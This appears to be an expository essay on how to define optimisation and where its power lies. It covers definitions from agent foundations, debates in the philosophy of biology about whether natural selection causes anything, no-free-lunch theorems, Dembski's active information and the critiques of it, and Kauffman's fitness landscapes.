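In the study of dynamical systems, an attractor is a set of states towards which a system moves from a surrounding basin. Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to that of an attractor. A critical review of his essay argues that the two are the same and that his clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin cannot stop it from reaching the target. This is right about a single disturbance. If disturbances keep coming, the speed of recovery also matters, since several small pushes could move the system out of the basin when one would not.

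If the definition is not new, its value has to come from its applications. The reviewer finds some of these weak because the definition leaves out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The definition doesn't require this ability, so bacteria spreading an infection and a climate in runaway warming also qualify as optimising systems. Flint would probably accept that result, since he holds that a tree optimises without being a goal-directed agent. The complaint is stronger against anyone who treats optimisation as a sufficient account of intelligence.

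The reviewer also objects to dividing states into those inside and outside the target set. This division doesn't fit Flint's example of a person earning money, because no particular balance counts as reaching the target. Several commenters proposed replacing the target set with a ranking or a numerical score, which would bring the definition closer to Yudkowsky's.

### Selection and control

Demski thinks the word "optimisation" covers two things, selection and control. In selection, a process tries out options, receives a score for each and outputs the best. Any option is available at any time, and trying one does not change how good the others are. In control, a system acts once in the world, and each action affects which options remain. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which gets one flight. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay, contrasts the missile with a device that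 could teleport its user to any point and back until the user found the target.

The distinction affects the choice of baseline. For a selection process, the baseline can be a random draw from its explicit set of options. The missile takes only one path, so to set a baseline someone has to decide where else it might have gone.

A run of gradient descent can look like selection or control. As a whole, it is selection, since only the final output matters and a bad intermediate estimate does no harm. But Demski observes that the part of a search that decides what to try next resembles a controller, because each trial uses computing time that the search cannot get back. The whole process and its individual decisions can therefore need different kinds of analysis, even though they consist of the same events.

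Natural selection is harder to classify. Demski calls it obviously a selection process, but one commenter found that it clearly meets only one of his criteria, direct feedback on each option. Evolution can reach only small modifications of existing organisms, earlier changes alter the environment in which later ones succeed or fail, and every generation has to survive, not just the last. Demski grants that evolution looks more like an algorithm that must perform acceptably throughout. He also considers treating selection and control as two ways of analysing a system, which fits evolution better than assigning it to one class.

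A bottle cap is a test case for all these definitions. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap than without, so a definition based on that difference counts the cap as an optimiser. Filan, who credits Demski with the example, says the cap is just a rigid object designed by an optimiser. Demski points out that it has no meaningful sensors or means of acting, unlike a thermostat, which detects a deviation and corrects it. Flint excludes the capped bottle because its water starts and ends in the same set of configurations, and a molecule placed outside the bottle does not tend to return.

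A reader of Flint's essay replied that one could enlarge the basin to include water outside the bottle. With an ordinary cap, the system would still not meet the definition, but it would with an imaginary cap that let molecules in and never out. This seems right, because the one-way cap would gather the water. But the definition gives this result only if the basin includes the outside, so whoever applies it still has to choose the basin sensibly.

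Filan hoped for a definition based on a system's internal workings, not just its behaviour, so that people could recognise a dangerous optimiser before running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

### Where the lost possibilities go

Flint describes his systems as physically closed, but a closed system cannot go from many possible configurations to few if every microscopic detail counts. Daniel C explains why in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025). The microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so they never take two different states of an isolated system to the same later state. Part of the system can still go from many configurations to few, but the rest must then preserve the distinctions that part loses.

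The difference can go into the surroundings as heat. It can also go into memory. Suppose that a switch is equally likely to be on or off, which is one bit of uncertainty. A device with a blank memory records the switch's position and turns it off if it was on. The switch is now certainly off, but the device's memory is as uncertain as the switch used to be. If the device already had a correct record, it could turn the switch off without adding any uncertainty anywhere. In general, the joint uncertainty of a device A and a subsystem S is

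H(A) + H(S) − I(A;S),

where H is the uncertainty of each, in bits, and I is the information they share. In the last case, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit before the device acts and 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 bit afterwards.

In the square-root program, many starting estimates lead to one final estimate, but the computer and its surroundings together do not converge. Information about the starting estimate mostly leaves the computer as heat. Flint can still say that the whole system is responsible for the result, since the estimate could not converge without the rest of the system, but not that the whole system, described in full detail, converges. He suggests an outside power source, which accounts for energy entering the system, but heat also has to be able to leave.

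Daniel C also tries to make the accounting independent of an observer's expectations. He uses algorithmic entropy, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of a state. The length depends on the programming language, but he argues that the effect is small for realistic computers. This is close to what the commenter who imagined the extra variables had hoped for. However, someone still has to decide how finely to describe the system, and the measure does not separate impressive optimisation from dull. Wiping a hundred random memory cells removes about a hundred bits from them by both this measure and the older one.

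*Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, says that agent foundations still has no accepted formal definition of optimisation. The group is inclined to count simple attractors as optimisers and to treat agents as the more interesting class. The trajectories of ergodic systems eventually spread over all the states available to them, so they cannot stay in a small target set for ever. The group therefore suggests that optimisation may be a temporary property of a trajectory.

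## The view that only the individual steps do any work

Every event in the evolution of the eye happened to particular organisms. A mutation occurred in one egg, one fish noticed a predator in time, and its neighbour did not. If someone listed all these events and their causes, adding "natural selection" would not seem to add another event. Talk of what the whole process achieved might then be only a convenient way of summarising what its parts did.

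Philosophers of biology have developed this idea in two ways. Statisticalists hold that natural selection is a statistical summary of individual births, deaths and reproductions, and so causes nothing. Causalists hold that selection does cause change in populations, but they disagree about where the causes act. Some place them at the level of the whole population. Others, the individualists, think they act on single organisms, and so, like the statisticalists, give the population as a whole no causal role.

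### Selection as a statistic

In *The Trials of Life* (2002), the philosophers Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew contrast a falling feather with a series of coin tosses. A physicist can work out the feather's path by adding the forces of gravity and wind. Coins need a different treatment. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and 100 tosses give 63 heads, we can attribute 60 of the heads to the coin's bias and the other three to chance, but neither bias nor chance is a force that pushed the total to 63. Each toss had its own causes, such as the flick of a thumb and the height of the throw, and the division into 60 and three only describes how the results add up.

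Walsh, Lewens and Ariew think that "selection" refers to the change a biologist expects in a population, and "drift" (change through chance) to the departure from that expectation. Biologists often treat the two as forces, like gravity and wind. Suppose green beetles survive better than brown ones, and a biologist expects 60 of the next 100 beetles to be green but finds 63. Selection corresponds to the expected 60 and drift to the difference of three. On this view, the green beetles can't be divided into 60 that are green because of selection and three that are green because of drift. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017) still hold this view in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*. They say that the quantities in population models explain and predict change without identifying its causes, and that selection and drift are not "discrete, apportionable causes".

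Statisticalists accept that being green helps a beetle. Mohan Matthen and Ariew separate the claim that variation causes change from the claim that selection causes change. They accept that a population with green and brown beetles will change because the two kinds differ, but they reject the idea that this variation sets off a further process, selection, which then changes the population. Once the green beetles have survived and bred more often than the brown ones, the population has already changed.

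One can reach a similar conclusion from the Price equation without being a statisticalist, as Bourrat (2019) does in *Evolution is About Populations, But Its Causes are About Individuals*. The equation divides the change in a population's average trait into a part for selection and a part for everything that happens in transmission, such as mutation:

Δz̄ = Δz̄ₛ + Δz̄ₜ.

Suppose average leg length rises by 3 millimetres in a generation, with selection contributing 4 and transmission −1. The 4 millimetres are part of the same change over the same period, not an earlier event that brought it about. Bourrat therefore says that selection constitutes evolutionary change and does not, strictly, cause it. He still calls himself a causalist, because he thinks describing a change as selection identifies what sort of causes it had.

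A good reason to include causes in the description is that counting descendants cannot distinguish a genotype that is worse at growing from one that was unlucky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two plant genotypes that grow equally well in the same conditions. Their seeds scatter at random over two soils, one of which contains lead, and by chance more seeds of one genotype land in the contaminated soil. That genotype leaves fewer descendants, but the entry denies that natural selection is occurring, because nothing about the genotype was responsible.

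A statisticalist can reply that selection concerns the expected number of descendants, which is the same for both genotypes. This gives the correct verdict, but working out the expected number requires causal knowledge of which differences between plants affect their growth. In 2016 Jun Otsuka made a more general case against the statisticalists, using causal models to provide a foundation for the standard equations of evolutionary genetics. Bourrat wrote in 2019 that no statisticalist had yet rebutted him. Otsuka's argument is more effective against the idea that evolutionary theory can do without causes than against Matthen and Ariew's separation of variation from selection. Matthen and Ariew can agree that the equations need causes and add that the causes are the differences between organisms.

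### Causes in single organisms

Frédéric Bouchard and Alex Rosenberg gave an influential statement of individualism in 2004. They argued that the causes at work in selection are the fitnesses of single organisms, which bring about later changes in the population. By fitness they mean how well an organism's features suit it to its surroundings, which affects how many offspring it has but is not the same as that number. Statisticalists and individualists can agree about every event in the life of a long-legged wolf and still disagree about what "selection" refers to. Individualists use the word for such facts as this wolf's legs enabling it to catch more deer, while statisticalists use it only for the resulting pattern in the population.

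Bourrat defends individualism using the interventionist account of causation. On this account, X is a cause of Y if some ideal intervention on X would change Y, where an ideal intervention changes X without separately changing anything else. A cause can be much smaller than its effect, as when one grain of sand makes a whole heap collapse. A mutation in one organism changes a tenth of a population of ten, but only a hundredth of a population of 100. The effect depends on the size of the population, but the mutation still occurs in one organism. Bourrat calls the mutation an individual-level cause with low stability, meaning that its effect varies greatly with the background.

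His main argument uses a simple model. Let z be an organism's trait and w its number of offspring, and suppose that w = βz + e, where β measures how strongly the trait affects reproduction and e covers other influences. If reproduction is asexual and the offspring are exact copies, the change in the average trait over one generation is

Δz̄ = β Var(z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of offspring. Var(z), the variance, is the average squared distance of the organisms from the mean, so it is a sum with one term for each organism.

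Suppose a population has four organisms with trait values 1, 1, 3 and 3, and each leaves as many offspring as its trait value. The mean trait is 2, the variance is 1, the average number of offspring is 2 and β is 1, so the mean trait should rise by 0.5. It does, because the next generation has two organisms with a value of 1 and six with a value of 3. If someone had changed one of the original organisms from 1 to 3, and its offspring had inherited the change, the variance would have been 0.75, the average number of offspring 2.5 and the rise only 0.3. Changing one organism would therefore have changed how the population evolved, as individualists claim.

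Brian McLoone, whose 2018 defence of population-level causes Bourrat is answering, thinks this leaves out variation. In a population of clones, every organism's heart helps keep it alive, but there is no selection, because the organisms are all alike. Variation belongs to a population, just as the frequency of red marbles belongs to a set of marbles and not to any one of them. Bourrat replies that establishing any causal claim requires variation. A botanist who wants to show that leaf area affects growth has to compare plants with different leaf areas, or change the leaf area in some of them, but nobody would conclude from this that leaf area acts on the population instead of on each plant.

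The reply works for the botanist, who is interested in how individual plants grow. It works less well for evolution, where the effect is a change in the population. In the example with four organisms, each contributes 1 to the sum of squared distances. After the intervention, the organism that still has a value of 1 contributes 2.25 and the others contribute 0.25 each. The intervention altered only one organism, but the contributions of the other three also changed because the mean moved. Bourrat acknowledges that such terms refer to the population mean and says that this is true of any standardised variable. Even so, the example shows that one cannot work out an organism's share of the change by looking only at that organism. An event in one organism can be a cause of evolution even if no organism has a fixed share of it.

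Otsuka, who is also an individualist, sometimes treats selection as the influence that β measures. Since β depends on the environment, someone could alter selection by changing the temperature or the supply of prey. Bourrat objects that β is a fixed parameter in this model, and that interventions apply only to variables. A larger model in which β varies with temperature avoids the objection, but then the environment is one of the causes, and it acts on every organism at once.

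### Whether a population can act as a whole

Roberta Millstein has argued since 2006 that selection is a causal process at the level of the population. Stuart Glennan, a philosopher who works on mechanisms, replied by distinguishing causal production from causal relevance. A bowling ball produces the fall of a pin by hitting it. Glennan's mother's failure to turn off a hose was relevant to the flooding of her basement, because turning it off would have prevented the flood. But her failure did not produce the flood, because a failure to act is not an event and cannot produce anything. Glennan thinks that facts about a population can be relevant to evolution but never produce it.

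Glennan's example is a pond of light and dark water bugs. The fish that eat them learn to look for the more common colour, so the rarer bugs survive better. When light bugs become common, the fish start to look for them and the dark bugs gain the advantage. The proportion of light bugs is therefore relevant to how long a light bug lives. But Glennan says that only individual fish and bugs do anything in the pond. The population is spread out and has no stable structure, and its members do not share a common fate, since a fish that eats one bug leaves the rest alive.

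Millstein, in *Natural Selection and Causal Productivity*, accepts the distinction for the sake of argument but denies that populations produce nothing. She points out that Glennan explains the behaviour of a whole by breaking it into interacting parts. An account of production that requires this breakdown will find production only among the parts. She prefers Wesley Salmon's account, in which a causal process is anything that can carry a mark through time, as a scuffed baseball keeps its scuff while it flies. Processes produce changes in one another when they meet, and this can be described without breaking them into parts. Millstein argues that populations interact with their surroundings enough like objects do to fit this account, so a population's present state can produce its later states.

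She also mentions a 1969 study of the species on which Glennan based his example. It suggested that the number of bugs at one place rose because a large group arrived together. This is weak support for her view, because it suggests that water bugs sometimes travel as a group, whereas the selection in Glennan's pond takes place when fish eat bugs one at a time.

Millstein's claim about causal relevance is better supported, and Glennan agrees with her about it. One can test it by changing the variation in a population while leaving each organism's properties alone. Suppose there are 100 asexual organisms of type A, which have two offspring each, and 100 of type B, which have one each. If the As live in one pond and the Bs in another, neither pond's composition changes. If each pond starts with 50 As and 50 Bs, each has 100 As and 50 Bs a generation later, raising the share of As from 50% to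 67%. The ponds evolve only when the types are mixed, even though the organisms are the same in both arrangements.

An individualist has a good answer to this version of the test. Every birth is the same under either arrangement, with the As having 200 offspring across the two ponds and the Bs having 100. The experimenter has changed only which births belong to which population, so we should expect the statistics for each population to change too.

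This answer no longer works if each pond has room for only 100 young and survival is random. In separate ponds, every organism then has one surviving offspring on average, whether A or B. In mixed ponds, 150 young compete for 100 places, so an A has 1.33 surviving offspring on average and a B has 0.67. An organism's number of surviving offspring now depends on its neighbours, although its own properties are unchanged.

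Bourrat accepts that there can be population-level causes in cases like these, provided that intervening on one organism changes the fitness of others, so that the organisms can't be treated as separate parts of the system. He gives selection of the kind in Glennan's pond as an example and says that whether the condition holds has to be checked for each population. He doesn't think this affects the argument about cases without such interactions. But food, space and nesting sites are limited for most organisms, so pure individualism may apply to rather few real populations.

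In 2005, Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber applied the interventionist test to an experiment by Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky had started some laboratory populations of fruit flies with about 4,000 founders and others with 20, all from the same stock. After about a year and a half, the frequency of a particular chromosome type varied much more among the populations with 20 founders than among those with 4,000. Because changing the number of founders, which is a property of a population, had changed the outcomes, Reisman and Forber concluded that drift is a population-level cause.

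A statisticalist can describe the same experiment in terms of coins. The percentage of heads varies more across runs of 20 tosses than across runs of 4,000, but the length of a run does not act on any toss. Whether the fruit flies count as evidence against statisticalism therefore depends on whether one accepts the interventionist account of causation, and the experiment cannot show whether that account is correct.

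Charles Pence argued in *The Causal Structure of Natural Selection* (2021) that the dispute combines several independent questions, including how to define selection and drift, how causation works in systems with several levels, and what counts as an evolutionary explanation. The positions overlap more than their names suggest. Matthen and Ariew accept that variation causes change, Glennan accepts that facts about populations are causally relevant, and Bourrat accepts population-level causes where organisms affect one another's fitness. None of them thinks a population has a power to change that is independent of its members and their interactions.

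### Evolution as selection bias

People outside academic philosophy sometimes take the blunter view that evolution is an observation, not a process. On this view, genes that help their carriers survive are common because the other genes have disappeared. Similarly, medieval buildings may look unusually solid because the flimsy ones fell down. Anyone who sees a purpose or a force behind the pattern has mistaken a selection effect for an activity. DNA molecules react and squirrels look for food, but evolution does nothing. Its defenders often add that nobody can say what evolution is supposed to maximise.

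The comparison with buildings leaves out reproduction. Old buildings do not produce new ones, and their survival has no effect on what builders will put up next. Surviving organisms do reproduce, and later mutations occur in their descendants, which is why Neander thought that selection helps to create new traits. Natural selection changes which organisms exist, whereas ordinary selection bias only gives an observer a misleading sample of an unchanged world.

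The squirrel is also a problem for this view. A squirrel consists of molecules, just as a population consists of organisms. If a thing made of smaller active things cannot itself be active, then the squirrel isn't really looking for food. But if the squirrel can be active, the fact that evolution consists of births and deaths is no reason to call it inactive. Someone could reply that a squirrel, unlike a population, has a skin and a nervous system and moves as a unit. That reply is close to Glennan's argument about populations, and it needs a theory of what makes something a unit, not just the claim that only the smallest parts are real.

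### Emergence and exclusion

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, developed this reasoning into a careful argument known as the exclusion argument. Suppose that thirst makes someone reach for a glass. The thirst depends on the state of the person's brain, so it could not be different unless something physical were different too. The brain state is also enough on its own to make the arm move. If the thirst is distinct from the brain state, then either the movement has two complete causes, like a death from two simultaneous bullets, or the thirst plays no part in causing it. It is hard to believe that every deliberate movement has two complete causes, so Kim concludes that the physical cause excludes the mental one.

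We can apply the argument to evolution by replacing the thirst with natural selection and the brain state with all the mutations, matings, births and deaths in a population. Those events and the conditions in which they occur are enough to produce the next generation. If selection is distinct from them, there is nothing left for it to cause.

Some people would answer that selection is an emergent property of the population. Whether that helps depends on the kind of emergence. A strongly emergent property would have powers that do not come from the parts, and there is no evidence that evolution has such powers. Mark Bedau proposed the more modest idea of weak emergence, in which a property of the whole follows from the parts and their rules, but one can derive it only by working through the interactions, usually by simulation.

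Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each round, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three of them are. One well-known pattern of five cells keeps changing for 1,103 rounds before it settles into still shapes, simple repeating ones and a few that travel away. The rules determine this number, but people discovered it by running the rounds. If the evolution of an eye is weakly emergent, someone could know every rule of mutation and inheritance and still have to follow the generations to find out what those rules produce.

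Weak emergence does not answer Kim's argument. Bedau accepts that the causal powers of a weakly emergent whole consist of the powers of its parts, and in the Game of Life only the states of a cell and its neighbours change that cell. Weak emergence does give a reason why knowing the rules for a single step may not help to foresee the result of many steps.

The more effective reply to the exclusion argument is that it applies equally to human plans. A chess player who moves a rook to trap a queen has a plan, but the firing of nerve cells is enough to move the player's hand. If the argument shows that selection did not produce the eye, it also shows that the plan did not move the rook. One can consistently accept both conclusions, but one cannot use the argument to show that people have real optimisation power and evolution does not. By the same reasoning, nerve cells don't do any work either,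 since each consists of molecules.

Kim thought that some large things have causal powers despite his argument. He pointed out that a table with a mass of ten kilograms has causal powers that none of its particles has. Its mass is nothing over and above the masses of the particles in their arrangement, so there is no second cause to exclude. He believed that thoughts and desires could also keep their causal powers if scientists could identify them with what goes on in the brain. Selection could keep its powers in the same way. If it is the births and deaths in a population, related in a particular way, then it can do whatever they do together.

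Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober made a related objection in 2007 to how some people test whether a whole has any causal influence of its own. The test is to change the whole while keeping everything about its parts the same. This is impossible, because a whole cannot change unless its parts or their arrangement change, so failing to find an effect this way does not show that there is none. The test with the two ponds avoids this mistake by keeping each organism's own properties the same but changing which organisms live together.

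### From organisms to steps

Most of this debate compares a population with its members at a single time. An update step is related to the whole process differently, because the steps happen one after another. Kim's argument concerns two candidates for the complete cause of the same effect at the same moment. Successive steps do not exclude each other in this way. A generation in which a light-sensitive patch spread and a much later one in which a lens became clearer could both be causes of the same eye. Even Glennan, who denies that populations produce anything, says that if A produces B and B produces C, then A produces C.

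The square-root program that Flint used as an example is a simple test of the claim that only the individual steps contribute to the result. Starting from 1, five updates bring the estimate to 1.413. If someone resets the estimate to 1 before each update, every update gives 1.2. Both runs apply the same rule five times, but only the chained run gets close to √2, because each of its updates after the first starts from the previous estimate.

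A defender of the steps will say that the two runs did not have the same steps, because the second update started from 1.2 in the chained run and from 1 in the run with the resets. That is correct if a step includes its starting point, and the whole process then adds nothing to the five steps taken together. But each step in the chained run starts from the result of the one before, so a complete description of the five steps already describes the accumulation. On this reading, the claim that only the steps do any work is true, but it is compatible with the view that the power lies in accumulation. If a step is only an application of the rule, the claim does conflict with that view, but the run with the resets shows that the claim is false.

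The exclusion argument also doesn't change how much optimisation power a result has. The best 20-site genotype scores 20 bits against a random draw whether selection is a force, a sum of events in individual lives or a pattern in the statistics. A statisticalist could even welcome the measure, since it is also a statistical description.

Explaining an outcome can also require more than listing its causes. Octopuses and humans separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses light on a retina. After the two lineages divided, the births and deaths that led to the octopus eye were all different from those that led to the human eye. A complete list for either lineage would include the causes of its eye but wouldn't explain why such similar eyes evolved twice. Explaining that requires describing what the two histories had in common, such as a long series of small improvements in vision that each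 lineage kept. Statisticalists can accept this explanation because they think selection explains changes in populations without causing them.

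## The view that the power comes from the environment and the supply of variants

Besides a long series of improvements, the octopus and human lineages shared two conditions. Slightly better eyesight was slightly more useful, and mutation kept producing animals that had it. If either had been missing, selection would have had nothing to accumulate. One could therefore attribute the optimisation power to the fitness landscape and the supply of variants, rather than to the steps or the whole process, which both depend on them. The case for this view starts with a theorem about search. Advocates of intelligent design use the theorem against Darwinism, but some versions of the view involve no designer.

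### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, for any finite sets of candidates and scores. A problem assigns a score to each candidate. A search method is a rule that uses the candidates already tested and their scores to pick an untested candidate to test next. If two such methods each test m candidates on every possible problem, any particular sequence of m scores comes up equally often for both. They therefore have the same average on any measure that depends only on the scores, such as the best score so far. The result also holds for methods that make random choices. A second theorem covers problems that change during the search, averaged over all the ways they could change.

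Many real methods retest candidates, but the theorem still applies if one counts only distinct tests. If a hill climber tests all its neighbours before moving, every neighbour counts as a test. The theorem does not cover computing time, and it does not directly cover gradient descent, which uses the slope of the loss as well as its value.

Suppose there are four designs in a row, A to D, each either fit (1) or unfit (0). This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible landscapes. One method, the climber, tests A first, then its neighbour B if A is fit, or D at the far end if A is unfit. Another, the contrarian, also tests A first, but then tests D if A is fit and B if A is unfit. Half the landscapes are smooth, meaning that fitness changes at most once along the row, as in 1110. The other half are rough, as in 1010. The table shows the average number of fit designs each method finds in two tests.

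| Method | Eight smooth landscapes | Eight rough landscapes | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Contrarian | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Two designs at random | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The climber beats chance on the smooth landscapes because neighbours there are usually alike, and it loses exactly as much on the rough ones.

The computer scientist Joseph Culberson, in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, explains the theorem by imagining an adversary who makes up a random score whenever the method tests a new design, and writes it down so that the answers stay consistent. Every landscape is equally likely to result. Since the adversary ignores which design the method has chosen, no way of choosing can improve the scores.

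When each correct site adds equally to fitness, mutation and selection need only about sixty attempts to find the best of the 20-site genotypes. Averaged over every way of assigning the genotypes different fitnesses, any method that never retests a genotype has to test about half of them, or 524,000, to find the best. By Culberson's argument, a given method can find the best genotype within 1,000 tests for only about 0.1% of those fitness assignments.

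Wolpert and Macready agree that nobody faces all possible problems with equal probability, but they point out that this alone doesn't favour any particular method. The eight rough landscapes are also a special selection, and the climber does worse than chance on them. The methods also tie under many unequal weightings, such as when one fixes a list of scores and averages over every way of assigning them to the candidates. A method does well only if it is "aligned" with the problems it is applied to.

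### Active information

William Dembski, a philosopher, and Robert Marks, an engineer, are advocates of intelligent design who have tried to measure this alignment. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, compare a search with what they call blind search, which means testing candidates at random. If blind search succeeds with probability p and the assisted search with probability q, the active information is

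I₊ = log₂(q/p).

Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different attempts open it with a probability of 8 in 100,000, or 13.6 bits of difficulty. If someone knows that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, so the probability rises to 8 in 3,125 and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. The active information is the difference, 5 bits.

A search that is certain to find the best 20-site genotype has 20 bits of active information, the same as the genotype's optimisation power against a random draw. But optimisation power describes a result, while active information describes a search and is negative when the search does worse than random guessing. For example, a burglar who wrongly believed that all the lock's digits were odd would have no chance of opening it.

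Dembski and Marks argue that a search can beat blind search on a hard problem only by using accurate information about the target or the structure of the search space. They attribute the weasel program's success, for example, to the score it gives partly correct phrases. In computer searches, they trace such information to "the action of the programmer", and they object to describing evolutionary algorithms as creating new information.

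Dembski and Marks then ask how anyone finds a good search in the first place. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), they treat searches as candidates and conclude that finding a good one is at least as hard as the original problem. Dembski gives an example in Evolution News & Views' *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (2012). Someone wants item 6 from a set of six. Rolling a die delivers it with probability 1/6. One machine delivers it with probability 1/2, but it is one of six machines, each of which delivers a different item with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/10. With no reason to prefer one machine, the chance of picking the right one and then getting item 6 from it is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, which is worse than rolling the die. In general, Dembski says, the chance of finding a search that raises the probability of success from p to q is at most p/q. The probability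 of finding such a search and then succeeding with it is therefore at most q × p/q = p.

In *Life's Conservation Law*, a paper quoted in the blog post *No Evo Challenge from Dembski*, Dembski and Marks do not dispute common descent, and they allow that natural selection may be the main mechanism of evolution. But they reject "the claim that evolution can create information from scratch".

The technical papers of 2009 and 2010 present arguments about searches in general, while the argument for a designer of life appears elsewhere. Mind Matters (2025) reports Dembski's argument that natural processes could not produce complex life without an intelligent source, because the complexity requires prior information. In *Irreducible Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future, he allows three ultimate origins for information: frontloading (putting it in at the start), brute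 chance, and an intelligence that does not reduce to anything else.

### Equal probabilities and physical laws

The example with the machines leaves out some of the successes. Someone who picks the wrong machine, which happens five times in six, still gets item 6 one time in ten. That adds 5/6 × 1/10, or another 1/12, so the total is 1/6, the same as with the die. *The Search for a Search* proves more generally that assisted searches perform on average like random sampling. Looking at random for a better search therefore neither helps nor hurts on average.

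Even this result depends on all six machines being equally likely. Dembski justifies that by the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any. This may be sensible for someone who knows nothing about the machines, but it does not describe how machines come about. If a workshop made nine machines that favour item 6 for every one that favours item 5, a random machine from the workshop would deliver item 6 with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. Dembski could fairly reply that the workshop now needs explaining, but nobody has shown that nature drew it at random from all possible workshops.

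The same problem arises for fitness landscapes. The theorem needs an average in which all landscapes count equally, and nothing in physics justifies that weighting. Culberson observes that the universe obeys strong laws and that conditions on Earth stay within narrow bounds, so not all possibilities are equally likely. He also points out that a typical landscape in the theorem's sense has no description much shorter than a complete list of its fitnesses. That list has about a million entries for 20 sites and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for 1,000 sites, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physical processes that follow fairly simple rules can't produce most of these landscapes. Culberson asked whether something like the theorem would still hold if the adversary had only a feasible amount of memory, and said he had no answer.

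Much of the dispute therefore concerns what real fitness landscapes are like. Felsenstein and English (2015) address this in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, a reply to Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert. Tom English had himself used the phrase "conservation of information" for the no-free-lunch results in 1996, before Dembski and Marks developed their version of it.

There is good reason to expect neighbouring genotypes to have similar fitness, because physical interactions are mostly local and a mutation that replaces one amino acid usually leaves most of the protein's shape, and nearly all of the organism, unchanged. Every child has dozens of new mutations, and most children are healthy. On a typical landscape in the theorem's sense, a child with one new mutation would be no more likely to survive than one whose DNA was a random string. The fact that most children are healthy despite their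 mutations is therefore strong evidence against the uniform average, though it doesn't show that small improvements lead all the way to an eye.

The need for prior information does not imply that someone knew the answer. A contributor to a forum thread, *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, recalls a critic who insisted that a genetic algorithm (a program that mutates, recombines and selects candidate solutions) was only repeating what its programmer had put in, but who then failed to find the solution the algorithm had found. Scoring a bridge design for strength and cost requires much less knowledge than designing the best bridge. By Dembski's measure the score still carries information, but this is information about how to recognise a good result.

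In biology, the environment can supply the score. Dembski accepts in Evolution News & Views that bacteria evolved an enzyme for digesting nylon, which people invented in 1935, and that the bacteria gained the new information from surroundings that presumably needed no intelligent guidance. He argues that the information was then already in those surroundings. But if every source of information needs an earlier source, a mind needs one too. Dembski ends the regress by calling intelligence irreducible. A physicist could end it with the laws of nature instead, and Dembski's argument gives no reason to prefer the mind.

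### Landscapes that selection can climb

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, studied which fitness landscapes allow evolution by natural selection, with no need to infer a designer. The online essay *Measuring the information-theoretic optimizing power of evolutionary-like processes* summarises his answer that some landscapes are too flat, others are too mountainous, and somewhat hilly ones are best.

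Kauffman's NK model makes this more exact. A genotype has N sites, each with two possible states, and each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other sites. The contributions are random numbers between 0 and 1, and fitness is their average. If K is 0, the better state at each site doesn't depend on the other sites, so the landscape has a single peak, with an expected height of 2/3.

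At the other extreme, every site affects every other, so a single mutation replaces all the contributions and neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitnesses. With 20 sites, a genotype is a peak if it is fitter than its 20 neighbours, so about one genotype in 21 is a peak, or about 50,000 in total. Most of these peaks are poor. With 1,000 sites, the average peak has a fitness of only about 0.53, compared with 0.5 for a random genotype. If each site interacts with only a few others, there are more combinations from which good ones can arise, and a mutation still leaves most contributions unchanged.

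A landscape can also be too flat, as it would be for a weasel program that recognised only the complete phrase.

The essay mentions the more hopeful argument that three-dimensional pictures of hills mislead us, because landscapes with many dimensions have much more room for long ridges. The NK model partly supports this. Even when all 1,000 sites interact, only one genotype in 1,001 is a peak, so most genotypes have a fitter neighbour. But the climb usually ends near average fitness, so having many dimensions is not enough to make a landscape good for evolution. The essay's author finds the standard replies to intelligent design good but not conclusive, and wants a proof that evolution can account for biological complexity. Kauffman's model shows what such a proof would have to establish about real landscapes.

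Landscapes also depend on how variants arise, because mutation determines which designs are neighbours. In the example with four designs, the landscape 1010 is rough. If mutation instead connected the designs in the order A, C, B, D, the same fitnesses would form the landscape 1100, which is smooth. The climber would then find two fit designs instead of one, although the environment would be unchanged. But the new order would also turn 1100 into 1010, so it would not help on average over all landscapes. Culberson makes this point about re-encoding a problem for a computer, which helps only if the new encoding suits the problem.

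He speculates that sexual recombination suits its problem fairly well, because it mixes stretches of DNA that already do something useful in a working cell. If so, part of the power comes from how organisms produce variants, and evolution can change that method.

### Why evolutionary programs need tuning

Experience with evolutionary algorithms supports the view that much of the optimisation power comes from the landscape. In *The Design of Evolutionary Algorithms*, the computer scientist Peter Jeavons (2022) says that these programs usually give satisfactory results only after a great deal of adjustment. He wrote the article for a symposium on whether evolution is compatible with design. He thinks the programs strengthen the case that evolution needs fine-tuning, but his observations about them do not depend on that conclusion.

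Evolutionary programs do well on separable problems, where each variable can be adjusted independently. Most possible problems aren't separable. Suppose some variables describe a lock and others its key. Once the key fits, changing either one alone will probably stop it from working, so even a poor lock and key can be a local peak that only several coordinated changes would improve. Jeavons cites a remark by Richard Watson that biologists have tended to assume that real landscapes provide a way round such peaks, while computer scientists have added mechanisms for escaping them.

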